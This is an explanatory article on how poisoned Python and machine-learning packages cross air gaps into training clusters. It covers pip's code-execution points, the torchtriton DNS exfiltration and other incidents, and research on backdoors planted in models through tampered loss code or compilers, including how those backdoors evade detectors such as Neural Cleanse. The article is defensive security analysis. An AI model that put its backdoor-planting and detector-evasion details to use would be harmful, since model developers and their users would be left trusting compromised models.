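# Poisoned Python and machine-learning packages, and what an air gap does not stop

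## How outside code reaches an isolated network and runs there

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a set of computers and outside networks. Governments put air gaps around classified systems, and operators of critical infrastructure put them around control systems. An AI developer may isolate a training cluster, the linked computers on which it trains models, to protect its data or models from theft.

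Isolated computers used for machine learning still need software, much of it from outside. Researchers write most of their programs in Python and rely on open-source packages that companies and volunteers publish on the internet and revise often. Someone has to bring these packages in through intake, the deliberate transfer of outside software into an isolated network.

Intake is risky because attackers sometimes poison packages by adding a payload (code that steals, spies or destroys) to a release that people already trust. They did this to the nightly test builds of the machine-learning library PyTorch in 2022, to the xz compression tools and the computer-vision library Ultralytics in 2024, and to LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, in 2026.

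### From an author's repository to a training cluster

Consider batchfeed, an invented library that hands training data to a model in batches. Its maintainers, the people with the right to change its code or publish it, keep the source code in a public repository on a site such as GitHub. Now and then they decide that the code is fit for others to use and publish it under a version number, such as 1.4.0. Batchfeed is a package, meaning a named unit of software, and version 1.4.0 is one release of it. (In the Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* the named unit is a "project" and "package" has two narrower senses, but everyday usage is looser.)

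Many maintainers release their packages through a build pipeline, an automated service such as GitHub Actions that tests the code, packs it into archives and uploads them. An attacker who controls the pipeline can change the published archives without changing the repository.

The archives are either source distributions or wheels. A source distribution contains source code that must be built before use. A build backend is the program that turns this code into a wheel, whose files an installer only needs to move to the right place. Wheels for numerical work often include extension modules, written in a language such as C or C++ for speed and already compiled into machine code. A reviewer cannot read machine code the way they read Python, so a wheel can be harder to inspect than its source.

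The pipeline uploads both archives to an index, a server from which installers fetch packages. Python's default index is PyPI, the Python Package Index, where any Python developer may publish. A researcher with an internet connection types `pip install batchfeed`. The installer, pip, looks up the name on PyPI, picks a release, downloads it and places its files in a directory called site-packages, where Python finds them. According to its *User Guide*, pip installs from a wheel if it finds a suitable one and from a source distribution otherwise.

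On an isolated cluster the same command fails because there is no route to PyPI. Batchfeed still gets there, and whatever it needs to run has to come with it.

### One request, many packages

Batchfeed needs other packages to run, perhaps one for arrays of numbers and one for reading compressed files. These dependencies have dependencies of their own, which are called transitive dependencies of batchfeed. Batchfeed does not run without them either, although nobody asked for them by name. By default, pip finds and fetches the whole set.

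Installing TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, brings in more than 20 other packages, according to *An Introduction to Software Supply Chains for Python Developers* by the security vendor Safety. The exact number varies by release and operating system, and a real training environment has several such libraries.

The situation is similar outside Python. In *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, Cox (2025) counted the dependencies of kubelet, a fairly small program that manages jobs on each machine of a cluster. It depends on 1,581 Go packages, which are small units of code, from 137 modules, which are closer to Python packages. Each module may have a different author, with different habits of code review and security, and Cox points out that users can seldom find out what those habits are.

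Building from source adds more packages to the set. The build backend is a package, and it may need others, such as a compiler for a Python dialect. These build dependencies run on the build machine but may not be among the packages that end up in use, so they are easy to overlook.

So requesting one package in practice means trusting dozens of groups of strangers. If an intake team examines batchfeed carefully but admits its dependencies unchecked, it has examined only a small part of what it lets in.

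### Crossing the gap

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines two systems as separated by an air gap if they have no physical connection and data passes between them only manually, under human control. Its example is a person carrying a disk across a room from one computer to the other.

Software enters in the same way, but with more steps. A staging machine with an internet connection collects the packages. *What Air-Gapped Systems Taught Me About Software Supply-Chain Trust* is an engineer's account of working with one such machine, which gathered source code, Python packages and documentation for a whole isolated environment. The files then cross by a controlled transfer, on a USB drive, a disc or a one-way link, and a server on the isolated side offers them to the cluster. *Air-Gapped Package Manager*, a guide from the data-science software vendor Posit, describes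 the same chain of downloader, removable media and offline package server.

For a few packages, pip alone is enough. On the staging machine, `pip download` saves batchfeed and its dependencies to a directory. After the transfer, someone on the isolated side runs `pip install` with `--no-index`, which stops pip from using a package index, and `--find-links`, which points it to the directory.

Larger organisations run a local copy of an index, so that staff on the isolated network can install packages much as they would outside. The program Bandersnatch can copy all of PyPI, which Patrick Smyth, of the software company Chainguard, put at 634,879 projects and 27.4 terabytes in May 2025. *Serve a restricted or air-gapped network*, from the makers of the index server velodex, points out that almost nobody on a given network will ever install most of that, and suggests copying only the packages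 that users have requested. A partial copy is also safer, because a full copy takes in every poisoned release on PyPI at the time, including releases of packages that no one at the site has heard of.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California uses a partial copy. Its shared server keeps each package that a user installs with pip, and the laboratory replicates this store to its classified network once a day. If a machine performs the replication, it falls outside Shirey's wording, which requires a person to take part in each transfer. The difference is small for poisoned packages, because in both cases someone has decided in advance to let Python packages in. A release that one user installs on the open side can be on the classified side a day later.

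### Three moments at which a package can run code

A malicious Python package does no harm until a computer runs its code. That can happen when someone builds or installs the package from source, when a program imports it, or when Python itself starts.

Building a package from source runs a program that the package includes or names. In older packages this is `setup.py`, an ordinary Python program. Newer packages name a build backend in `pyproject.toml`, and pip calls that backend. In both cases the code runs with the permissions of the person who typed the command, before anyone has used the package. For newer packages pip sets up a separate build environment, but this only keeps the build tools apart from other packages. The backend can still read the user's files, as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains. The handbook also cites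 a count that Christopher Ariza presented at the 2026 PyTexas conference, which found that 454 of the top 1,000 packages on PyPI still include a `setup.py`. That probably overstates the exposure, since many of these packages also publish wheels, and pip does not run `setup.py` when it installs a wheel.

Installing a wheel doesn't run the package's code, because pip only unpacks files. But if even one transitive dependency exists only as a source distribution, pip builds it, and arbitrary code runs during the build, as Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* describes. To prevent this, pip's *Secure installs* gives the option `--only-binary :all:`, which makes pip refuse source distributions and report an error. The intake team must then do without the package or build a wheel on a disposable machine.

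Running `pip download` on the staging machine can execute a package's `setup.py`, because pip tries to build a source distribution even when the user wants only the file. Embrace The Red's *Malicious Python Packages and Code Execution via pip download* demonstrates this. The staging machine has an internet connection, and everything bound for the isolated network passes through it. A payload that runs there could tamper with the other packages waiting for transfer.

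The second opportunity comes when a program runs the line `import batchfeed`. Python then finds the package and executes its top-level code, meaning every instruction outside a function. Legitimate packages use this to set themselves up. In April 2026 two poisoned releases of lightning, a library for organising PyTorch training, used it to start a background thread that ran the payload while the import finished normally, so the researcher saw nothing unusual.

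Python 3.15, released in October 2026, adds a `lazy` keyword for imports. According to the Python release notes, a lazy import postpones loading a module until the program first uses it. The payload in a lazily imported package therefore does not run if the program never uses the package; otherwise it still runs, only later.

The third opportunity requires no import at all. Each time Python starts, it reads the files in site-packages whose names end in `.pth`. Their proper job is to add directories to the list of places where Python looks for modules. For backward compatibility, though, Python also executes any line that begins with the word `import`, as the documentation of Python's *site* module sets out. Here is a harmless file of this kind:

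```
# hello.pth, in the site-packages directory
extra_modules
import sys; print("hello.pth ran before your program")
```

Python skips the comment, adds the directory `extra_modules` to its search list if that directory exists, and runs the last line. `import sys` is there only because Python requires the line to start with `import`; any other statement can follow the semicolon. From then on, the message appears whenever someone starts Python in that environment, whatever program they run. One of the poisoned LiteLLM releases hid its payload in such a file. On a cluster, where a training job commonly starts one Python process for each accelerator chip, a single `.pth` file can run hundreds of times within seconds.

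After processing the `.pth` files, Python tries to import a module called `sitecustomize`. System administrators use it for local settings, but a package can also run code this way by placing its own `sitecustomize.py` in site-packages. A related module, `usercustomize`, serves the same purpose for a single user.

Python's developers are closing part of this route. *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026) proposed retiring the `import` lines, and Python 3.15 began the process. Python 3.15 still executes them in most cases, but Python 3.18, due in 2029 at one new version a year, will ignore them. The replacement is a file ending in `.start`, which names a function inside a package for Python to call at startup. An inspector can look up a named function more easily than decipher a long line of code. But a malicious package can also name a function, and in its *PEP 829* decision, the Python Steering Council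 accepted the change and asked for the text to acknowledge that the broader threat of installed packages running code at startup remains. Starting Python with `-S` disables all these startup files, but it also stops Python from looking in site-packages, so it suits an audit better than a training run.

A wheel can carry a `.pth` file, a `sitecustomize.py` or a poisoned import as easily as a source distribution can. Wheels therefore protect a machine only during installation, and malicious code can still run when Python starts or the package is imported. If the staging machine for an isolated network downloads only wheels and never imports them, a payload stays inactive there and may first run on the cluster.

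### What admission grants

On the cluster, batchfeed runs with the permissions of the researcher who started the job. Python gives packages the same permissions as the program that loads them, so outside code that passes intake has the same rights inside the network as the staff's own code. If the researcher can read the training data, so can batchfeed. It can also alter a model as the job saves it, or delete last month's results. Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain* distinguishes the path from the payload and argues that isolation controls only the path. Sonatype has an interest in this argument because it sells tools for screening packages, but the way Python runs packages supports it. The air gap still restricts what a payload can do once it is inside, above all whether it can send anything out.

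The public index does not take over the work of screening. In *Addressing dependency version confusion exploit chain*, a discussion on Python's own forum, one participant argued that the ecosystem exists to make sharing code easy, and that people who need more security have the means to pay for it. Whatever one thinks of that as a policy, it describes where the burden falls at present. An organisation that runs an isolated network has these measures available:

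1. Fix which index each package comes from, so that a stranger's package cannot take the place of a private one with the same name.
2. Check who built and published the release.
3. Wait some days before taking in a new release, in case others discover a payload first.
4. Inspect the code before admitting it.
5. Rebuild the package from its source and compare the result with the published file.
6. Keep a list of everything installed, so that staff can find a bad release once someone has reported it.
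7. Limit what an admitted package can reach, and prepare to remove it and repair the damage.

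## What an air gap stops and what it lets through

Suppose a training job on the isolated cluster has just imported a poisoned release of batchfeed. The air gap stops the payload from doing anything that requires contact with the outside during the attack, but it does not stop harm that requires only the machine the payload runs on.

The table groups payloads by aim, with examples from several kinds of software because the known poisoned Python packages cover only some aims. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that gives access, or a chosen result, to someone who knows the trigger.

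| Aim | Needs a connection during the attack? | Recorded example | Effect of an air gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing data | Yes, outgoing | LiteLLM (2026): the payload sent credentials to the attackers | Blocks the theft unless the data finds another way out |
| Taking remote orders or fetching more code | Yes | xz (2024): the backdoor acts when an attacker connects to the machine | Blocks orders from outside, but not from someone inside |
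| Mining cryptocurrency | Yes, to get work and hand in results | Ultralytics (2024): the payload ran a miner | Earns the attacker nothing, though it may waste computing time |
| Spreading | Depends on the route | Shai-Hulud (2025): a worm published poisoned releases from its victims' accounts | Blocks spread over the internet, but not within the network or on USB drives |
| Destroying | No | node-ipc (2022): a release overwrote files on computers in Russia and Belarus | Usually none |
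| Falsifying results | No | Stuxnet (found in 2010): operators saw normal readings during sabotage | None |
| Planting a backdoor in the product | No | XcodeGhost (2015): a tampered build tool added malicious code to iPhone apps | None |

### Where isolation works

Most known poisoned Python packages belong to the first two rows. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code in PyPI Ecosystem* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) collected 4,669 malicious package files and found that stealing information and executing commands were especially common. Many such packages contain only a small loader that downloads the real payload from a server, so on an isolated cluster the download fails and the attack ends.

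An air gap also blocks traffic that many firewalls let through, such as DNS queries, the lookups that turn internet names into addresses. The payload in the PyTorch nightly builds of 2022 sent stolen files out inside these queries, which could not have reached the internet from an air-gapped network.

So isolation is a strong protection against the attacks that defenders have caught, but those attacks probably make it look more effective than it is. People find some poisoned packages because network logs show data going to an unfamiliar server. A payload that only alters a calculation would not show up in those logs, so it would be less likely to be found and added to a collection of known poisoned packages.

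An air-gapped network also has to control what leaves it. Researchers take out results, logs and finished models, usually through the same kind of controlled transfer that brings packages in. A payload could hide a stolen password in one of those files, although the attacker would then have to get hold of the file. Electromagnetic emissions from the hardware could also leak data, so a draft security standard for AI developers, discussed at the end of this section, requires shielded rooms as well as an air gap.

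An air gap stops malware from spreading to public package indexes, but not necessarily to the cluster's internal index. The first version of Shai-Hulud, in September 2025, spread through npm, the main public index for JavaScript, by stealing its victims' publishing credentials and using them to release poisoned versions of their packages. It could not have reached npm from an isolated cluster. But if the researcher's account is allowed to publish to the cluster's internal index, a payload written for that purpose could poison the packages there, and other researchers would install them.

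### Payloads that carry their orders with them

An attacker who cannot send orders can write them into the payload beforehand. The payload may act as soon as it runs, or only under a set condition, such as a certain date, a particular computer name or the presence of another program. The event-stream attack of 2018 depended on such a condition. According to Cox, the malicious code in this npm package targeted one application, the Copay bitcoin wallet, and harvested wallets when it ran as part of Copay. The code could identify its target without a connection, but it still needed one to send out what it stole.

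An air gap can stop malicious code that needs the network to choose its targets. In March 2022, the maintainer of node-ipc, a JavaScript package, released a version that overwrote files on computers in Russia and Belarus. The code looked up the computer's location through an online service, so it would probably have done nothing on an isolated machine. A version that checked the computer's time zone or language setting instead would have needed no lookup, so it could have run there.

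Isolation can even trigger an attack. In November 2025, GitLab's security researchers described a new version of the Shai-Hulud worm that tried to delete the user's files if it lost access to both GitHub, where it put stolen data, and npm, through which it spread. Most isolated machines would have escaped because the worm needed a program called Bun and had to download it if it wasn't installed. On an isolated machine that already had Bun, the lack of a connection could have triggered the deletion.

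The best-documented case of sabotage behind an air gap is Stuxnet, which damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, of the security company Symantec, analyzed the program in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). Stuxnet contacted two outside servers when it had a connection. But the computers it needed to reach were unlikely to have one, so its makers built everything the sabotage required into the program itself.

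On each computer, Stuxnet searched for the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers, and then for a controller connected to particular frequency converters, which set the speed of motors. If the motors ran within the expected range, it monitored them for about two weeks. It then raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, waited about four weeks, and lowered it to 2 hertz. An earlier version, which Symantec analysed in 2013, closed valves on the centrifuges while replaying readings recorded during normal operation, so the operators saw nothing wrong.

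How Stuxnet entered the plant is only partly documented. Each copy recorded the computers it had passed through, and Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections to five organisations with a presence in Iran. Kaspersky, another security company, later identified the five as Iranian companies, some of which supplied industrial control systems. The program spread on USB drives, over local networks and inside project files, where engineers store the code for their controllers. The earlier version spread only through project files. A contractor could have carried Stuxnet into the plant in an infected project file brought in for work there.

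Who did so is not publicly established. Yahoo News reported in 2019 that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer to do it, but the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2024 that the man was Dutch. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

A poisoned package has an easier path than Stuxnet had. Stuxnet used several previously unknown flaws in Windows to spread between computers, and it carried stolen signing certificates to look legitimate. With a poisoned package, the intake team itself carries the code across the gap, and Python runs it without the attacker having to exploit a flaw. But Stuxnet's makers knew in detail what equipment the plant used, while someone who poisons a public library may know almost nothing about the clusters where it will end up.

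### A backdoor planted through the training code

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) tests what an attacker can do by changing one piece of code in a machine-learning library, knowing only roughly what kind of model the victim will train. The paper calls the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the running code or the finished model. It does not discuss air gaps, but an attacker outside an isolated cluster is in the same position.

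The attack targets the loss, a number that measures how far a model's answers are from the correct ones. During training, a program repeatedly gives the model a batch of examples, computes the loss, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the loss. An attacker who controls the loss can therefore determine what the model learns.

The tampered code computes the loss as usual. It then makes altered copies of some examples, adds a trigger to each, and gives them the labels that the attacker wants. A trigger might be a small pattern of pixels in the corner of a photograph. The code computes a second loss on these copies and returns a weighted sum:

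total loss = α₀ × (loss on the real task) + α₁ × (loss on the backdoor task)

The rest of the training program works normally and lowers this total, so the model learns both tasks. The training data on disk stays clean because the altered examples exist only in memory during training.

The two weights α₀ and α₁ are hard to choose. The model doesn't learn the backdoor if α₁ is too small, and it gets noticeably worse at its real task if α₁ is too large. The right balance depends on the data and the model, which a blind attacker can't see. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov solved this with an existing optimisation method that recalculates the balance during training. In a test with two backdoors in one model, this gave slightly better accuracy on every task than fixed weights.

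The table gives their main results. The figures before each arrow are for a model without the backdoor, and the figures after it are for a model with one.

| Real task | Trigger and its effect | Accuracy on the real task | Success of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern: the model answers "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | One pixel: the model answers "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
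| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | A toy in the scene: the model answers "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Counting faces, fine-tuned | One pixel: the model identifies four chosen people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judging film reviews, fine-tuned | The name "Ed Wood": the model calls the review positive | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. The film-review backdoor starts at 53% because an ordinary model already calls about half of the altered reviews positive. It is also the most troubling of the five in practice, because anyone who mentions the director triggers it, so the attacker does not have to alter the input. The face-counting backdoor succeeds least often, but it makes a model that seems to protect privacy do the opposite.

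Accuracy tests would not reveal any of this, because the largest loss on the real task is 0.4 percentage points, which is within the variation people expect between training runs.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then tested three defences, each representing a wider class, on an object-recognition model. Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that changes the model's answer on every image. SentiNet looks for image regions that influence the answer unusually strongly. Gradient shaping limits how much any single training example can affect the model. The researchers got past the first two by adding a third term to the loss, which trained the model to look normal under the test. They didn't need to adapt the attack to gradient shaping, because the tampered code affects every batch and its examples are not rare outliers. The backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time against each defence, and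 accuracy on the real task fell by at most 0.9 points.

A better defence may be to check the computation. The extra loss terms require extra passes through the model, and these change the computational graph, which records every operation between the input and the loss. An expert could approve and sign a correct graph, and the training program could check its own graph against it at every step. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a prototype and knew of no efficient way around it. But they assumed that the attacker controls only the loss code. A poisoned package has the same permissions as the training program, so it might be able to alter the check too.

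The extra passes also take time and memory. An attacker can reduce this overhead by tampering with only some batches, and most users don't know exactly how long training should take. A developer that repeatedly trains similar models on the same machines has a better chance of noticing the overhead.

Reading the source code remains the most direct defence, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov accept that it can find a backdoor of this kind. In 2020 the automated tests of three popular PyTorch libraries would have missed such a backdoor, because they checked only the dimensions of the loss and never its value. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) judged that poisoned code could affect the widest range of victims of any route to a model backdoor, since so many projects use the same library, but they did not count real cases.

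### Backdoors that appear when a model is compiled

Before using a trained model, developers often run it through a machine-learning compiler, which turns it into fast machine code for a particular chip. Compilers enter an isolated network through intake, like other packages. In the PyTorch nightly attack, the attackers imitated a package that was a compiler component, but their payload stole files and did not alter models.

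In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed how a malicious compiler could plant a backdoor in a clean model. They modified TVM, a widely used open-source compiler, to add a small detector to each model it compiled. The detector checks every input for a trigger. If the trigger is present, the compiled program replaces the model's answer with the attacker's, and otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged.

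Because the attackers write the detector themselves, the trigger can be as complex as a password. In the image example, it consists of tiny colour differences in a patch of ten by ten pixels, with 300 bits of entropy, or 2³⁰⁰ possibilities. In text, the trigger can be the spacing between successive uses of the word "and". That version has only about 22 bits, but a search of Wikipedia found no text that would set it off by accident.

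In tests, the backdoor worked every time and did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs. This is possible because the backdoor is ordinary program logic alongside the model, so the model doesn't have to learn anything.

For the same reason, most defences check the wrong part of the system. Clifford and colleagues assessed each existing type, mostly by argument rather than by testing. Inspecting the training data cannot help because the data is clean, and examining or retraining the weights cannot help because the compiler never changes them. Running test inputs through the compiled model fails because nobody will guess the trigger.

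They thought compressing images or adding random noise could destroy this version of the trigger, although an attacker might design a sturdier one. They also thought it could be useful to run the model twice, once with noise added, and compare the answers, which would double the computation.

They also examined a compiled language model with Ghidra, a tool for analysing machine code. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program of several tens of thousands of lines. They concluded that an analyst who knew the exact attack could find it, but in general the search was hopeless. They advise users of safety-critical models to refuse models that someone else has compiled, as well as proprietary compilers that nobody can verify.

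*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't need a malicious compiler. The attacker supplies a model that behaves well before compilation, even on inputs with the trigger, but the trigger works once a genuine compiler has compiled the model.

The attack exploits rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Compilers rearrange calculations to make them faster, which changes a model's outputs, typically by less than a millionth. In a normal model such differences almost never matter. Chen and colleagues adjusted a model so that, when an input contains the trigger, a value inside the model is just below a threshold before compilation and just above it afterwards. They then trained the later part of the model to give the attacker's answer when the value is above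 the threshold.

The tests covered six image models, three compilers and two kinds of hardware. The trigger succeeded in 96.6% to 100% of cases in the compiled models but did no better than chance in the uncompiled ones. On inputs without the trigger, the compiled and uncompiled versions gave the same answer at least 99.9% of the time, so comparing them would not alert anyone. The manipulated models were up to about three percentage points less accurate than clean ones, but a user who downloads a model rarely has a clean version to compare it with. The attack also worked 99% of the time on two text models, BERT and RoBERTa.

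Four backdoor detectors, including Neural Cleanse, found nothing suspicious in the uncompiled models. Fine-tuning helped more. Chen and colleagues tried it on three models, and the backdoor's success rate fell from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%. Clean models would have scored about 10%, 10% and 1%, so some of the backdoor's effect remained.

The researchers also tested 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found what they call natural triggers, which nobody had planted, in 31 of them. They searched for inputs on which a model was almost exactly undecided between two answers, so that rounding could change the result, and then reduced each input to the features that mattered. The remaining patterns were still large. The finding shows that compilation can change a model's answer where the model is least certain, not that a third of popular models contain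 backdoors.

Researchers on an isolated network bring in trained models as well as packages, and the attack means that a model may pass every test as delivered but misbehave once compiled. The intake team, or whoever deploys the model, therefore has to test the compiled version too.

### When the model leaves the network

Unlike a centrifuge plant, a training cluster makes a product that is meant to leave. The developer may publish a model's weights or let customers use the model over the internet. If the model contains a backdoor, the attacker can then send it an input containing the trigger, just as any other user sends a question. The attacker doesn't need to reach the cluster, because the developer releases the backdoor along with the model.

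Whether a backdoor leaves the air-gapped network depends on where it is stored. Tampered loss code puts it in the model's weights, so it leaves with them. ImpNet's backdoor exists only in the compiled program, so it stays behind if the developer exports the weights and compiles them elsewhere with an untampered compiler. Chen and colleagues put a latent backdoor in the weights that works only after a suitable compilation, and they could tune it to a single combination of compiler and hardware. In one test, the trigger succeeded 99.8% of the time on the chosen combination and no better than chance on five others.

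Attackers have already used this route for ordinary software. In 2015 someone put a modified copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps, on Chinese file-sharing sites, where developers went for faster downloads. The copy, which researchers named XcodeGhost, added malicious code to every iPhone app built with it, without the developers' knowledge. Cox recounts that the code reached users in at least two widely used apps.

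No comparable attack on a model is publicly known. The poisoned machine-learning packages found so far stole credentials or mined cryptocurrency. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training. That case shows that altered code can disrupt a developer's training runs, but it did not involve a poisoned public package, and ByteDance did not report a backdoor.

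The experiments also have limits. In each of the three, the attack's inventors also measured it, using image classifiers and fairly small text models. The text model in the blind attack had 82 million parameters, or weights, far fewer than a current large language model. The experiments did not test whether the blind attack would work as smoothly in a training run across thousands of chips, with engineers watching the loss closely. The mechanism does not depend on size, though, because any model trained to minimise a tampered loss will learn whatever lowers that loss.

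History gives some reason not to dismiss an attack just because it is still theoretical. Cox describes a security review of the Multics operating system that the US Air Force began in 1972 and that led to a report in 1974. The reviewers considered how someone might add a backdoor that opened only on one very unlikely input. The xz attackers built a backdoor with that property fifty years later.

### What security proposals for AI developers recommend

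Most proposals for protecting AI developers start with theft, the harm that isolation prevents best. The standard reference is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND on how to keep attackers from stealing a model's weights. Whoever has the weights can run the model without paying for its training. The report describes 38 distinct ways of attacking and defines five security levels, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The levels correspond to attackers of increasing ability, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations.

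*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later work by the report's lead author, Nevo, treats an air gap as something a capable attacker may cross. It lists "digital access to air-gapped networks" among attack methods, along with deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain. Such an attacker can combine the two by using a poisoned package to cross the air gap.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since applied the same approach to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It introduces supply chain assurance at the third of five levels. Protection at the top two levels could require isolated facilities and compartmentalised supply chains, with some measures needing government support and years of preparation. Insights are harder to isolate than weights. A developer can keep weights in a few guarded places, but RAND points out that insights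 are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

The most detailed proposal for the fifth level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It is a preliminary draft by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group working with AI developers and government specialists. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It covers sabotage among other dangers, and its list of assets to protect includes inputs that could poison or backdoor a model.

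Their whole network is air-gapped. Within it, stricter zones called "weight enclaves" hold the systems that work directly with the most sensitive models, including the systems that train them. Only approved code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and researchers may not write and run code there interactively. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to keep anyone from copying the weights out even if the other defences fail.

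Under these rules, batchfeed could not go straight from PyPI into a training job. It would first enter a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, for screening. It would then have to be tested and signed before it could run in an enclave. The rules are looser outside the enclaves because researchers, and AI models that run experiments for them, need to try things quickly. Code that has not passed full human review may run there on confined machines with few privileges.

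This is a sensible response to the weakness of a bare air gap, because it treats admitted code as dangerous until someone has examined it. The bandwidth limit and the signature protect less against a backdoor than against theft. A backdoor does not noticeably increase a model's size, so it can leave with an approved release. Clifford and colleagues point out that signatures show who produced a file, but that its user still has to trust that producer's whole supply chain. If the testers miss a payload, the developer signs it along with the rest of the code.

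Much therefore depends on the screening. Thiergart and colleagues include rules for detecting poisoned training data, attempts to manipulate AI models, and malicious patterns in code, including code written to fool a language model that reviews it. They call reliable detection an open research problem and consider the best current methods insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They also warn that an attacker might poison software and training data together, so that each makes the other more harmful. The draft requires developers to isolate incoming material and invest in detection research, without claiming that the research will succeed.

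## Fixing which index each package comes from

An installer has to fetch a package before anyone can screen it, and it may fetch the wrong one. Package names are unique only within an index. If an installer uses two indexes and finds batchfeed on both, it has to choose one, and the two packages may come from unrelated people. In December 2022, people testing PyTorch got the wrong package this way.

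### The torchtriton incident

PyTorch publishes nightly builds, which are automatic snapshots of its latest code. In 2022 these builds used torchtriton, a compiler for deep-learning operations. PyTorch kept the builds and torchtriton on its own index, and its install command made pip use that index as well as PyPI. Nobody had registered the name torchtriton on PyPI.

Someone then did so, and uploaded a copy of the package with an extra program inside. According to PyTorch (2022), people who installed the Linux nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December received that copy. The project found out on the afternoon of 30 December.

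The extra program collected the computer's name, the user's name, the working directory and the environment variables, which often contain access keys for cloud services. It also read the list of user accounts, the user's Git settings, the first 1,000 files in the home directory, and the `.ssh` directory, where developers keep keys for logging in to other machines. It uploaded only files smaller than 99,999 bytes.

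Ducklin's *PyTorch*, an analysis published by the security company Sophos, explains how the program sent out the stolen data in DNS queries. The program compressed and encrypted the data, turned it into letters and digits, cut it into short pieces, and looked up each piece as if it were the name of a server under h4ck.cfd. The domain's DNS server received every lookup, and with it the data. Ducklin guessed that the limits on files were there to keep the number of lookups from attracting attention. Every copy of the program contained the same encryption key, so anyone who had recorded the queries could read the stolen files.

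The payload ran only when a program imported `triton`, the module inside torchtriton, and PyTorch did not import it by default. Someone who installed the nightly build but never imported `triton` therefore probably lost nothing. TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise* cites reports of more than 2,000 downloads, which is better read as an upper limit on the number of victims than as a count. PyTorch published a command that looks for the malicious file without importing the module, since importing it would have run the payload.

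The uploader claimed to have meant no harm. In a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, the uploader described the upload as research, said they had warned Meta, PyTorch's creator, on 29 December, and called sending so much data a wrong decision. According to a notice on h4ck.cfd, reproduced in Security Affairs' *PyTorch compromised to demonstrate dependency confusion attack on Python environments*, the program sent details such as the computer's name and working directory. The notice did not mention private keys, which aren't needed to identify a computer's owner. Wiz (2022) also records a claim that the uploader deleted the data. The victims could not check this, so the safe course was to replace their keys.

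PyTorch withdrew the affected builds and renamed its dependency to pytorch-triton. It registered the new name on PyPI with an empty placeholder so no one else could take it.

### How pip chooses between two indexes

PyTorch explained the attack by writing that PyPI "takes precedence" over other indexes. Many news reports repeated this, but pip has no such rule. pip's *Finding and choosing files (index and PackageFinder)* describes the procedure, which in outline is this:

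1. pip collects the files listed under the requested name from every place it has been given: the main index (`--index-url`, which is PyPI unless the user changes it), any further index (`--extra-index-url`), and any directory or page named with `--find-links`.
2. It discards files that don't suit the request, for example because they are for another version of Python or another kind of machine.
3. It sorts the remaining files by preference and takes the best one.

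When several indexes offer a package, pip mainly prefers the highest version number. A user, theherk (2016), ran into this years before the PyTorch attack. Theherk had a private package at version 2.1.0, and PyPI had an unrelated package with the same name at 2.2.0. Theherk set the private index as the main one and PyPI as the extra, then asked for version 2.0.0 or later. pip installed 2.2.0 from PyPI. Theherk called this counter-intuitive, but a pip contributor disagreed and said pip was installing the latest version among the indexes given.

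Pip treats all its indexes as equals and normally takes the highest acceptable version, whichever index it comes from. Making the private index the main one gives no protection, because a stranger can publish a package with the same name and a higher version number.

How this rule applied to torchtriton is less clear. adamcysec, in *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack*, states the rule correctly and adds that the attacker used a version one higher than PyTorch's. But commenters in *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th* (2023), a Hacker News discussion started by ivan_z2000, looked at the files and found that a nightly build dated 30 December required exactly `torchtriton==2.0.0+0d7e753227`. The part after the plus sign is a local version label, which identifies one particular build, so a higher version number would not have met the requirement. Anaconda's *torchtriton*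 page lists the same version among PyTorch's genuine builds, and the commenters reported that the poisoned file was on PyPI under that version too.

If they were right, the two files tied on version. Theherk had noticed that when the request named an exact version, pip followed the order of the indexes. PyTorch's install command listed PyPI first, as the main index, so pip would have chosen PyPI's file in a tie. This would explain why the project believed that PyPI always takes precedence. The explanation is likely but not established, because pip has replaced its resolver since 2016 and its developers do not list index order among the criteria. Sarahan (2024) also notes in *PEP 766* that PyPI forbids local version labels, and the commenters did not explain how the file got past that rule.

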